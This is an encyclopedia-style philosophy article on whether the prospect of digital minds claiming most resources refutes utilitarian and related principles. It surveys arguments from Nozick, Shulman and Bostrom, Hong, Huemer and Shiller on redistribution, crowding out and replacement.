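# Whether human dispossession by digital minds refutes a moral theory or is an implication to accept

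## What does the dispute over human dispossession concern?

Human dispossession is a problem in moral philosophy about who should have the world's resources if some beings could get much more good out of them than people can. These beings are digital minds, which run on computer hardware and are assumed to have welfare that matters for its own sake. If such a mind gains far more welfare than a human does from the same land, money or electricity, some familiar moral principles, applied without exceptions, imply that humans should lose most or all of their resources to digital minds. Some philosophers accept this implication, called the dispossession result. Others find it so plainly wrong that they would rather give up one of the principles behind it. The dispute is about ethics, and readers can follow it by assuming that digital minds with welfare are possible.

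### Nozick's utility monster

The puzzle is older than the interest in digital minds. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American political philosopher Robert Nozick imagines "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more utility (roughly, well-being) from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarianism says one should do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. Since every sacrifice to a monster raises the total, the theory seems to require that we all be sacrificed in "the monster's maw". Nozick finds this unacceptable, and he thinks the mere possibility of such beings counts against the theory.

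The word "any" matters because it rules out a good reply that utilitarians normally have to worries about lopsided distributions. A loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than for someone with a full larder, so total well-being tends to be highest when people share fairly evenly. But Nozick stipulates that the monster gains more from a loaf than others lose by giving it up, however much it has already eaten. If the last loaf is worth 50 units of well-being to a starving woman and 5,000 to the monster, handing it over raises the total by 4,950. The monster only has to gain more from the next loaf, and need not be happier overall than everyone else.

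Nozick's passage belongs to a discussion of side constraints, limits on what one may do to a person whatever the benefit to others. He objects to the milder utilitarian claim that one may make a person suffer a little to spare someone else slightly greater suffering, and the monster is an extreme case of what that claim permits. He also raises a similar concern about a case in which humans benefit. Perhaps people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. He suggests that a view allowing people to sacrifice animals almost without end would then make animals too subordinate.

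### The principles involved

Utilitarianism combines separate claims, and a person can accept some without accepting the others. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* distinguishes several of them, two of which matter most here. Welfarism is the view that only welfare makes outcomes better or worse. If a storm brings down an old oak that nobody sees or cares about and in which no animal lives, welfarism implies that the world is no worse for it. Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. A nurse with one dose of painkiller acts impartially if she gives it to the patient in worse pain, even though the other patient is her cousin.

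*Totalism*, an Oxford thesis defending the view of the same name, defines it as the claim that one population is better than another if and only if it contains more well-being in total. *Population Ethics* uses the example of having children to show that the number of people is not fixed. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live a good life, and the well-being in that life would exceed everyone else's combined losses. Totalism implies that the world would be better with the child in it. Like welfarism, totalism concerns only outcomes. It is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and it leaves open what anyone ought to do.

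These definitions don't refer to human beings, which hardly mattered for most of the history of ethics because no known creature looked like a utility monster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that technology could change this, since software is quick to copy and can run fast on little income. They think "utility monster" is a potentially offensive name for someone with unusually great needs or an unusually good life, so they propose "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. If they are right, a government or a company could choose whether to build minds like the one Nozick imagined, and how much to give them.

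### Three grades of dispossession

The claim that humans should lose their resources covers outcomes of quite different severity.

The bluntest form of dispossession is redistribution, in which resources held by existing humans go to digital minds instead. Shulman and Bostrom describe the extreme case, where super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone complies with what morality requires. On a simple utilitarian view, we ought then to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. Humans whose work still raised the welfare of digital minds would keep enough to go on working.

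In crowding out, humans' share of common resources shrinks because the number of claimants grows, without anyone confiscating anything. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, a regular payment from taxes to everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund pays 8 billion people $10,000 a year each, or $80 trillion in total. If 792 billion digital minds gain an equal right to the payment and the fund stays the same size, everyone gets $100 a year. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human with no other income would starve. Paying according to benefit instead of in equal sums would not help the humans, because the money that buys a human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

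Replacement means that no humans follow the present ones. It need not make any living person worse off. The last human generation could grow old in luxury, with digital minds in place of grandchildren. Nozick raised a smaller version of this case when he asked whether one may kill a person if one immediately substitutes another who will be as happy as the victim would have been. The substitution changes neither total utility nor its distribution, so neither gives grounds for an objection. Replacing the whole species need not involve killing anyone, and the digital minds would be happier than the people whose places they took.

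An objection to one grade of dispossession may have no force against another. "These things are ours" is a serious objection to redistribution. It is much weaker when the resource is a public fund to which digital minds also have a claim, and it doesn't apply to peaceful replacement, because nobody takes anyone's property. A philosopher may therefore confidently reject redistribution but be unsure about replacement. Others will mind the end of humanity more than any loss of wealth.

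### Better outcomes and required actions

Someone could believe that a world of flourishing digital minds would be better than a world of flourishing humans and still deny that anyone ought to bring it about. Getting from "better" to "ought" requires a further principle, such as the utilitarian one that we ought always to produce the best outcome available. Most other moral philosophers reject that principle, at least in that unrestricted form.

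A mother buying her daughter's dinner may accept that a hungrier child's dinner matters just as much, and she may well be right that giving him the money would be the better outcome. Few people think she is therefore obliged to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), common-sense morality seems to demand impartiality mostly in particular roles, such as that of a judge or an umpire. The article quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that no individual's good is more important than any other's from the point of view "of the Universe". Thomas Nagel, also quoted there, agrees, but doubts whether that point of view should dominate our decisions, given that each of us has our own life to live.

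The mother has an agent-relative reason, one that depends on the agent's own ties or position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the idea with a phone call. Suppose I have reason to ring a friend because the call would make someone happy. I would have just as much reason to ring a stranger if that would produce as much happiness, so my reason is agent-neutral. If instead it matters that the call would make *my friend* happy, nobody can fully state my reason without referring to me, so it is agent-relative. Reasons of this kind might permit humans to keep resources that digital minds would use better, even if this makes the outcome worse. Whether belonging to the same species can ground such a reason, as the tie between parent and child seems to, is contested.

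A few philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step. John Taurek denied that the goods of separate people add up to an overall good in any meaningful sense. He recommended that a lifeguard who can save either one drowning swimmer or five flip a coin, so that each of the six has an equal chance. On his view, even the claim that dispossession would be *better* is unfounded, because there is no total good for the digital minds to increase. An obvious objection is that most people are sure the lifeguard should save the five.

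### Creating digital minds and sharing with them

Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of how to regard the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries from the question of what to do if they already exist. Similarly, a couple deciding whether to have a third child faces a different question from a couple with three children and too little dinner. The second couple has a third child to feed, whether or not they thought having one was wise.

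A moral view can give sharply different answers about whether to create digital minds and how to treat them once they exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better *for* someone, so creating a happy being is not in itself an improvement. Someone who holds this view can deny any duty to create a future full of blissful digital minds. Once the minds exist, though, the view gives humans no protection, because there is now someone for whom more resources would be better. Nozick makes a related point about human children. Parents might plan to have a child and kill it at three, and argue that otherwise it would never have lived. He replies that an existing person has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims.

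Digital minds would have claims on resources once they exist, so the question of how to share resources can also bear on whether to create them. Shulman and Bostrom mention that Nicholas Agar argues roughly that if posthuman beings with greater moral status or capacity for well-being would have a dominant claim on resources, humans have a moral reason not to create them. Agar grants that sharing would go badly for humans and uses this as a reason not to create such beings, so his argument doesn't help anyone living after they have been created.

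### One conditional, two conclusions

The two camps can agree that if these principles hold and digital minds are super-beneficiaries, then humans should lose their resources to them. Someone who accepts the principles and the facts may infer the conclusion, which philosophers call biting the bullet. But it is just as valid to start from certainty that the conclusion is false and infer that either one of the principles or the claim about digital minds is false too. Deriving the result more carefully therefore does not settle which inference to draw.

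A few pages before introducing the utility monster, Nozick remarks that consistency arguments do not tell us which view to change. He imagines a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat in the one spot where doing so will smash a cow's skull, and asks what principle would forbid this yet allow killing cows for the pleasure of eating them. A reader who finds no such principle might give up meat, or might decide that swinging the bat is all right. A utilitarian can likewise say that the monster example reveals a conflict between the theory and our intuitions without showing which to give up.

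Rejecting the conclusion also doesn't settle which premise is wrong. It might be welfarism, impartiality, the adding up of different people's welfare, or the step from "better" to "ought". A revisionist response changes or limits one of these premises so that the conclusion no longer follows.

Philosophers often call an argument like Nozick's a *reductio ad absurdum*, but the name covers arguments of unequal strength. Nicholas Rescher, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, distinguishes refutations that end in a self-contradiction from those that end in a falsehood or merely in something implausible. The ancient proof that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of length ends in a self-contradiction. It starts from the assumption that both are whole-number multiples of some unit, chosen so that the two numbers have no common divisor greater than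 1. A few lines of algebra then show that both numbers must be even, which means they share the divisor 2. Nobody can keep the assumption by accepting this result, because the result contradicts it.

The dispossession result, by contrast, involves no contradiction. "Humans should hand everything to digital minds" is grim but consistent, and totalism does not contradict itself by implying that the resulting world would be better. Rescher's treatment of inconsistent sets of statements shows that refuting the theory requires a further premise. Given "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", supposing A yields D but no contradiction. If A stands for the moral principles and D for the loss of human resources, a critic must add "not-D", the judgment that humans should not lose everything. That judgment is a moral premise like the others. A critic who is sure of it will take the argument to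 end in a falsehood, while one who merely finds D hard to believe has only Rescher's weakest form of reductio.

Philosophers usually handle such a clash with reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. One starts from considered judgments about cases, looks for general principles that fit and explain them, and where the two conflict, adjusts one or the other until they agree. Biting the bullet means adjusting the judgment to save the principle. The utility monster is among the standard cases for testing the principle of utility. Rawls wanted the starting judgments to come from people who are informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, and the last condition is hard to meet for humans judging their own dispossession. Even the firmest convictions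 count only as "provisional fixed points", which a strong enough theoretical case can dislodge.

How strongly the utility monster counts against totalism depends partly on the alternatives. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves (2017) surveys the main theories of which populations are better than which, called axiologies, and finds that each faces serious objections. Impossibility theorems explain why. For various lists of attractive conditions, mathematicians and philosophers have proved that no axiology can meet every condition on the list. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology appears to be a matter of which intuition one is "least unwilling to give up". Anyone who rejects totalism because of the utility monster will therefore have to give up some other conviction, and how hard that is depends on the axiology they adopt instead.

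## Which principles lead to human dispossession?

At least four arguments lead to human dispossession, and only one requires simply adding up everyone's welfare, so giving up totalism is not enough to avoid the result. The arguments have different outcomes for humans. Under one, existing people have to hand over everything they own. Under another, they keep their property but lose most of their share of public money. A third ends with no humans, and a fourth with humans whose lives are barely worth living.

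### How digital minds could benefit more than humans

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare out of resources than humans do. Several depend on digital minds being easier to make and maintain, and require no unusual capacity for joy. Once someone has built one digital mind, copying it takes only more hardware, and the copy is mature from the start, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to bring up. A digital mind also doesn't need housing, clean air or medicine. They imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

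Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that, with enough hardware, digital minds could also run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, so that one calendar year might contain thousands of years of experience. The cost would rise with speed, at first roughly in proportion, so a rich digital mind could keep buying more subjective time long after a rich human had run out of useful things to buy. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, notes that not everyone thinks more subjective years would mean more well-being, and cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen.

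Other items on the list concern pleasure. Boredom and tolerance reduce human pleasures, and designers could leave both out of a digital mind. They might also give it pleasures more intense than any a human brain can have. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasure is far below the possible maximum. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few seconds, but no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Evolution therefore favored a capacity for intense pain more strongly than one for intense pleasure, an imbalance that designers of digital minds would not have to copy.

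*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the discussion website Effective Altruism Forum, raises doubts about both ideas. One concern is that a mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That is a drawback if a good life needs a balance of different goods, but not if pleasure is all that matters. The commentary also suggests that the most intense pleasure possible is probably equally intense in every conscious mind. This depends on how one compares feelings across minds, which is notoriously difficult.

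The remaining items depend on what welfare is. If it consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. Giving a mind superhumanly *strong* preferences is harder to make sense of, because the standard mathematics of preference compares strength only within a single agent. If welfare consists in goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of those too. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources it uses, the most efficient choice is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

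Shulman and Bostrom consider the case for super-beneficiaries fairly robust because their list covers the main theories of welfare. On almost any theory, low living costs alone would be enough to make digital minds super-beneficiaries. But the Forum commentary fairly objects that the first item on the list, the ability to reproduce quickly, would make digital minds numerous without necessarily making them efficient at turning resources into welfare. If a billion digital minds each needed as much as a human to live an equally good life, they would have a billion claims on resources, but favouring one of them over a human would not produce more welfare. Some arguments for dispossession require this efficiency, while for others large numbers are enough.

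Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, defines a utility monster by how efficiently it turns additional resources into well-being, whatever the total well-being in its life. On this definition, a digital mind with a fairly dull existence could qualify if a little more electricity greatly increased its well-being. Ponthiere uses the definition to answer many people's objection that a utility monster is impossible because no single life could be better than a very large number of other lives.

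Whether anyone will build super-beneficiaries soon is a separate question, and many experts doubt it. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate was that super-beneficiaries would account for 7.5% of total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. One reason respondents gave was that there would be little commercial incentive to create them. That seems right for minds built to feel bliss, but less so for minds that are cheap to copy and run, which a company employing digital workers would want.

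### From efficiency to a duty to transfer

As an invented example, suppose $10,000 can keep either one human or 100 digital minds alive and content for a year. If each contented year counts as one unit of welfare, moving the money from the human to the digital minds loses one unit and gains 100, so the total rises by 99.

That $10,000 pays for the human's food and shelter. The rest of her money, which she spends on things like holidays or a bigger house, does her less good, so the case for transferring it is even stronger.

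Let *h* be the welfare a human gets from the next unit of resources and *d* the welfare a digital mind would get from it. Transferring that unit from the human to the digital mind raises total welfare whenever *d* is greater than *h*, so maximizing the total requires transfers until the two are equal. If *d* stays above *h* even for the human's last meal, she ends up with nothing.

If the number of digital minds is fixed, *d* might well fall, for example because running a mind faster gets increasingly expensive as hardware approaches its physical limits. Copying avoids this, because the next $10,000 can pay for 100 new minds instead of more luxuries for the existing ones. But a utilitarian who relies on copying has to count the welfare of minds that don't exist yet as a reason to spend money on them, which totalism allows. The utilitarian doesn't need totalism if the existing digital minds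 can put all the resources to good use themselves.

The utilitarian duty to transfer therefore rests on three moral premises. A unit of welfare counts equally whoever has it, welfare adds up across beings, and we ought to do whatever makes the sum largest.

None of this requires digital minds to matter more than humans. Shulman and Bostrom use a separate term, "super-patient", for a being whose higher moral status would make its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities, which could exceed the human level. Many people hold that nothing can have a higher moral status than a human being. Even if they are right, the human still loses in the example, which already gives every contented year the same weight.

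People much more often object to the duty itself. Many moral theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's to give away as wrong. The Forum commentary cautions against assuming that every such theory is so lenient, since at least one philosopher has argued that contractualism, which bases morality on principles people could reasonably agree to, demands as much aid to others as utilitarianism does. Shulman and Bostrom address their other argument to people who think this objection leaves humans safe.

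### Equal payments and equal votes

Three principles that many non-utilitarians accept are enough to lead to human dispossession: the state should not discriminate when it pays out benefits, citizens should have equal political rights, and people should be free to have children. None of them involves adding up welfare or doing what is best overall.

In the basic-income example above, the arrival of 792 billion digital minds cut everyone's payment from $10,000 a year to $100. One million digital minds that doubled their number every month would outnumber humanity after thirteen months and pass 792 billion after twenty. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if copying continues as long as it is profitable, competition could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital worker, which may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then depend on the basic income just as it became inadequate.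 Raising it would not help for long if the extra money went into making more copies, each with its own claim to a payment.

The Forum commentary objects that non-discrimination does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to those who are not disabled. If humans need more money than digital minds to survive, the state may pay them more.

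This is a good objection to an equal stipend, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose a human needs $10,000 a year and a digital mind $100. Meeting every need would cost $80 trillion for the humans and $79.2 trillion for the digital minds, about twice what the fund contains. If everyone received the same proportion of their needs, each human would get roughly $5,000, and nearly a third less once the digital population doubled again. The fund would grow if digital workers added to the economy, which these figures leave out. But unless it grew as fast as the number of claimants, paying according to need would only delay the shortfall.

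Votes raise a similar problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) uses an imagined digital mind called Emma, who thinks much as an ordinary adult does, to explain why such a mind might have a serious claim to a vote. Laws and economic rules shape Emma's life, but she is not allowed to vote, own property or make contracts, so she seems to have the same interest in political participation as anyone else. If every mind like Emma had a vote, humans would soon be a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the majority would control transfer payments and the system of property rights.

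A digital majority that controlled property law could go beyond crowding humans out and redistribute human property. Humans who had lost most of their basic income but still owned houses and land would keep them only as long as the majority allowed. Equal voting does not imply that the majority *should* take them, and it might well choose not to. But a procedure most people consider fair could leave humans without the power to prevent their own dispossession.

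Some political philosophers would reject the utilitarian argument but still face one based on equal citizenship. John Rawls thought that a just state should distribute rights, opportunities and income regardless of how strongly citizens feel about what they receive, so a digital mind's greater capacity for enjoyment would not entitle it to a larger share. But he also held that anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, a view of what is worth pursuing in life) is a full and equal member of society. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle have both capacities, even without being conscious. Extending citizenship to such systems on human terms would entitle them to vote and to equal consideration when the state distributes income, so a Rawlsian would still have to worry if there were many of them.

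Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think human terms would suit these citizens, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same person over time and in what they need to go on existing. Counting them would be hard because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, a thousand copies might be entitled to only one vote between them.

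Unlimited freedom to reproduce is the most doubtful of the three principles. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit this, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that nobody could win an election by making copies, for instance by making the original and the copies share one vote. Applying such limits to digital minds need not be discriminatory if we would accept them for ourselves.

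Bostrom and Shulman (2023) draw the same conclusion more directly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. The basic-income and voting cases therefore show that people cannot keep all three principles and also protect humans. But limits on copying have to come early, because a digital mind that already exists needs its income whether or not its creator had permission to make it, and refusing to pay would punish it for something it didn't do.

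### Replacing humans one at a time

Hong examines theories of value instead of rights. He assumes that the resources needed for one happy human life could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. He then formulates Beneficent Replacement, the principle that any population containing a happy human would be better if it had ten such digital minds in that human's place and were otherwise the same.

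Suppose a future population would consist of 100 happy humans, each with a welfare of 1. Beneficent Replacement implies that the population would be better if ten digital minds, each with a welfare of 100, replaced one of the humans. It would be better again if ten more replaced another human. After 100 replacements, there would be 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. These are alternative populations that might exist in future, so "replacing" a human can simply mean that digital minds come into existence instead.

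The final inference relies on transitivity, the principle that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives two arguments for it. One is that people with circular preferences would let others exploit them. Someone who has A, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and would end up with A again but less money.

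Huemer's other argument for transitivity uses four unrelated things, where A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Getting A and C must be better than getting B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But B is also better than C, and D is better than A, so getting B and D must be better than getting A and C, which is a contradiction. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity, though Huemer notes that even they acknowledge how intuitive it is.

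Beneficent Replacement matters because so many theories of value imply it. The most obvious is totalism, since each replacement removes 1 unit of welfare and adds 1,000, raising the total by 999.

Averagism, the view that one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher, gives the same verdict. The average starts at 1 and rises to about 10 after the first replacement, when 109 beings have a total of 1,099 units of welfare. It keeps rising because each newcomer's welfare is above the average, and it reaches 100 when only digital minds remain. Averagists often disagree with totalists about whether adding people improves the world, but that disagreement does not help humans here.

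Prioritarianism gives less weight to the welfare of blissful digital minds, but it can still favor replacing a human with several of them. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Hong illustrates the view by adding up the square roots of individuals' welfare. A human at 1 then contributes 1, and a digital mind at 100 contributes 10 instead of 100, but ten such minds together still contribute 100. Even if all welfare above the highest human level counted for nothing, ten minds at that level would contribute more than one human. Prioritarianism helps a badly off person who competes with a better-off one for a benefit, but replacement compares one human life with ten better ones.

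On critical-level views, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some critical level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is worth living. Each being contributes its welfare minus the critical level, *c*. A human then contributes 1 − *c* and ten digital minds contribute 10 × (100 − *c*), so the digital minds contribute more whenever *c* is below 111. A critical-level theorist can therefore reject the replacement only by setting the level at more than a hundred times the welfare of a happy human. Every human life would then make the world worse, and as Hong remarks, someone who believed that should favour extinction anyway.

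Totalists and averagists don't really need the sequence, since they can compare the first population with the last and see that total or average welfare has risen. The sequence is useful against someone who has no complete theory but finds each replacement hard to object to. One can still refuse the first replacement, as Hong does using a theory he designed to keep humans. Holders of the strictest person-affecting views also refuse it, because they say it is better for nobody.

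Hong gets from "better" to "ought" by assuming consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are. He grants, however, that there may be other moral reasons against replacing humanity.

### Adding digital minds and then levelling

In the remaining argument, no digital mind is better off than a human. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised its structure for a puzzle about human populations, where it leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), this says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The same steps work if the extra beings are digital minds.

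Suppose 100 humans each have a welfare of 80, on a scale where anything above 0 makes a life worth living. Then 10,000 digital minds are added, each with a welfare of 2. They live apart from the humans, use resources nobody else was using, and leave the humans no worse off. Finally, resources are redistributed so that all 10,100 beings have a welfare of 4.

| Stage | Each human | Each digital mind | Total welfare | Average welfare |
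|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 80 | none exist | 8,000 | 80 |
| After the addition | 80 | 2 | 28,000 | about 2.8 |
| After the levelling | 4 | 4 | 40,400 | 4 |

The premise behind the addition is that creating beings with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make the world worse. Adding the 10,000 digital minds seems to harm no one, because the humans are as well off as before and the digital minds have lives they would rather have than not.

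The levelling relies on a principle that Huemer, following an earlier writer, calls non-anti-egalitarianism. If two outcomes contain the same individuals, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, then that one is better. Huemer argues that anyone who denies this must think equality can make things worse, and almost nobody does. The levelled outcome is better than the one after the addition in all three respects. If it is therefore the better outcome, and the one after the addition is at least as good as the one with only humans, then by transitivity the levelled outcome is better than the one with only humans, even though each human's welfare has fallen from 80 to 4.

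Parfit's version is open to an objection at the first step, since someone could say that the world after the addition is neither better nor worse than the original, nor equally good. Huemer answers this by making the original people slightly better off as well. Here, the digital minds might do work that raises each human from 80 to 81. The total after the addition is then 28,100, and levelling everyone at 4 still raises it to 40,400. The addition is better for the humans, and if we count the interests of beings who would not otherwise exist, it is better for them too. So a person who sees no value in creating happy beings has little reason to object to the addition, though she may still refuse to rank the final outcome above the first.

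The humans lose 7,600 units of welfare in total from the levelling, and the digital minds gain 20,000. The digital minds are super-beneficiaries only in Ponthiere's sense, because resources do more for them than for the humans at that point. None of them has a life that anyone would envy. This makes the result harder to accept in one way, because the humans' loss doesn't even give anyone a magnificent life that would justify it. On the other hand, the humans survive. Repeating the process with larger numbers of worse-off digital minds could bring human welfare as close to zero as one liked, but the argument never requires extinction.

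Theories that agree about Beneficent Replacement disagree about this argument. Prioritarians who value welfare by its square root must approve both steps, because the value of the outcome rises from about 894 to 15,037 and then to 20,200. Averagists reject the addition, which cuts average welfare from 80 to less than 3. Critical-level theorists also reject it if their critical level is above 2. With a critical level of 10, for example, each new digital mind counts as a loss of 8. Averagists can therefore reject the argument at its first step, but they must still accept that replacing all the humans with happier digital minds would be an improvement.

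Rejecting the addition doesn't help once the digital minds exist, because the argument for levelling doesn't depend on any view about the value of creating anyone. People who allowed the addition because it was harmless may struggle to explain why 10,000 minds should stay at 2 so that 100 humans can stay at 80.

### What each argument assumes

All four arguments rely on impartiality, or equal consideration of interests, but impartiality alone does not lead to human dispossession. Suppose an official has one day's electricity to allot, and both a human and a digital mind want it. If she gives their equal interests equal weight, she could give all of it to the one who benefits more, divide it equally, or toss a coin. Only the first choice favours super-beneficiaries, and we need a further principle to show that she ought to make it. Equal consideration also does not settle whether she should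 create more digital minds.

The arguments for dispossession rely on different further principles. Denying that we must always do what is best blocks the utilitarian duty to transfer. The replacement and levelling arguments then remain only as claims about which outcomes are better. The basic-income argument is unaffected because it does not rely on that duty.

| Premise | Utilitarian transfer | Basic income and votes | Beneficent Replacement | Addition and levelling |
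|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Needed | Needed, as equal treatment by the state | Needed | Needed |
| Adding up welfare | Needed | Not needed | Needed in some form, but an average or a weighted sum will do | Needed only in a weak form: a higher total and average, more equally shared, is better |
| Value in creating happy beings | Needed only if the transfer pays for new minds | Not needed | Needed at least in this sense: the newcomers' welfare counts in favour of the swap | Not needed, provided that adding them is not bad |
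| Transitivity | Not a separate premise, since totals are already in order | Not needed | Needed, unless one compares the first and last populations directly | Needed |
| A duty to do what is best | Needed | Not needed | Needed only to get from "better" to "ought" | Needed only to get from "better" to "ought" |
| Anything else | Digital minds gain more even from a human's last resources | Freedom to copy, and public funds that grow more slowly than the population | Ten far happier minds cost no more than one human | What the humans give up does more good for the digital minds |

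## Why do some philosophers accept the result?

Philosophers who have argued for dispossession in print mostly argue for replacement, and would let living people keep what they own. The fullest case is Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). He argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. He starts from a principle about harming future generations that most people already accept, and tries to show that they should accept replacement too. He doesn't rely on totalism or any other complete theory of value.

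### Better lives by design

Shiller makes two assumptions about technology. One is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. He acknowledges that artificial consciousness is the most controversial part of this assumption and defends it only briefly. He argues that if engineers can replicate what neurons do, they can build creatures that act as we do, and that we would then be under considerable pressure to believe these creatures also have experiences.

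Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave human defects out of digital minds. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. We have therefore inherited bodies that ache and wear out, desires that nothing could satisfy, and a tendency to be cruel to outsiders. Designers could make minds that are wise, kind, emotionally stable and permanently healthy. Shiller asks only what we should do once we can make such minds, so it is no objection that companies may have little reason to make them.

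### From avoiding harm to conferring benefits

Shiller starts from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. Under this principle, we should not improve our own well-being if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist.

The last clause deals with the non-identity problem. A country's choice between coal and solar power changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, the people alive will be different from those who would have lived under the other policy. A woman born into the hotter world would never have been born if the country had chosen solar power, so if her life is worth living, the choice of coal has not made her worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to keep polluting for profit, and the principle accounts for that judgment.

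According to the Future Beneficence Principle, we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do it at a "comparatively low cost to ourselves", again even if this affects who will exist. Shiller argues that we have no good way to accept the principle about harm and reject the one about benefit.

Someone might distinguish polluting from declining to make a sacrifice by saying that a polluter makes the future worse, whereas a person who declines to make a sacrifice merely allows it to be less good. Shiller finds this distinction between doing and allowing suspect. He thinks it seems plausible only because it often coincides with the difference between intending a bad result and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions. But the distinction also seems plausible in cases where intentions don't differ. Most of us think a driver hurrying to save five people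 from drowning may drive past a sixth person who needs help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road. He intends neither death, so intention can't explain the difference.

Shiller has a better reply to another suggestion, that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one energy policy would lead to future people with a well-being of 60, and another to entirely different people with a well-being of 80. Choosing the first policy doesn't lower anyone's well-being, because the people at 60 would not otherwise exist. A duty "not to lower" well-being therefore rules out that policy only if it forbids choosing the population at 60 when the one at 80 is available. But then it is hard to see why we may choose the population at 80 when artificial creatures could have 200.

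Shiller doubts that history is heading in any particular direction when so much depends on what we choose. That doubt counts against the reply that 80 is where history is heading, and that we must not do worse than that but need not do better. The reply also gets pollution wrong, because an economy that already runs on coal is heading for a hotter world, so cleaning up would count as optional generosity.

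A critic would do better to say that pollution is wrong because it violates the claims of the people who will suffer from it. Nozick's example of parents who have a child in order to kill it suggests that owing your existence to someone doesn't cancel your claims against them. Likewise, a woman born into a ruined climate might have a claim to safe air and water even though she would not have existed without the pollution. A digital mind that nobody creates has no claims, so on this view it is wrong to pollute but not wrong to decline to create happier beings, which is the asymmetry that Shiller says we cannot justify.

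This view permits too much. Suppose we could leave our descendants either comfortable or, with almost no sacrifice on our part, extremely well off, and that different people would exist in each case. Nobody in the comfortable future would have a claim against us, yet many people think we should choose the better one. Anyone who agrees has accepted something very like the Future Beneficence Principle, and can resist replacement only by restricting that principle to human descendants or by finding another fault in the argument.

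Shiller has a second argument for treating harms and benefits symmetrically. Most policies with large long-term effects will do both good and harm. If we had special reasons not to harm future people and no reasons to benefit them, we might have to reject policies that are good on the whole, so benefits must carry some weight. That is right, but benefits could outweigh harms without giving us a reason to create anyone. Parents may think it is all right to have a child because the good things in her life will make up for her illnesses and disappointments, without thinking that such good things give every couple a reason to have another child.

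### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and Shiller thinks they could do more good sustaining artificial creatures than sustaining humans. He compares this choice with the one parents face under the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence, the principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child, and Shiller regards the difference between silicon and flesh as morally irrelevant. He prefers his own principle because it also counts the benefits to every later generation, which would keep accumulating if we could create a lasting utopia.

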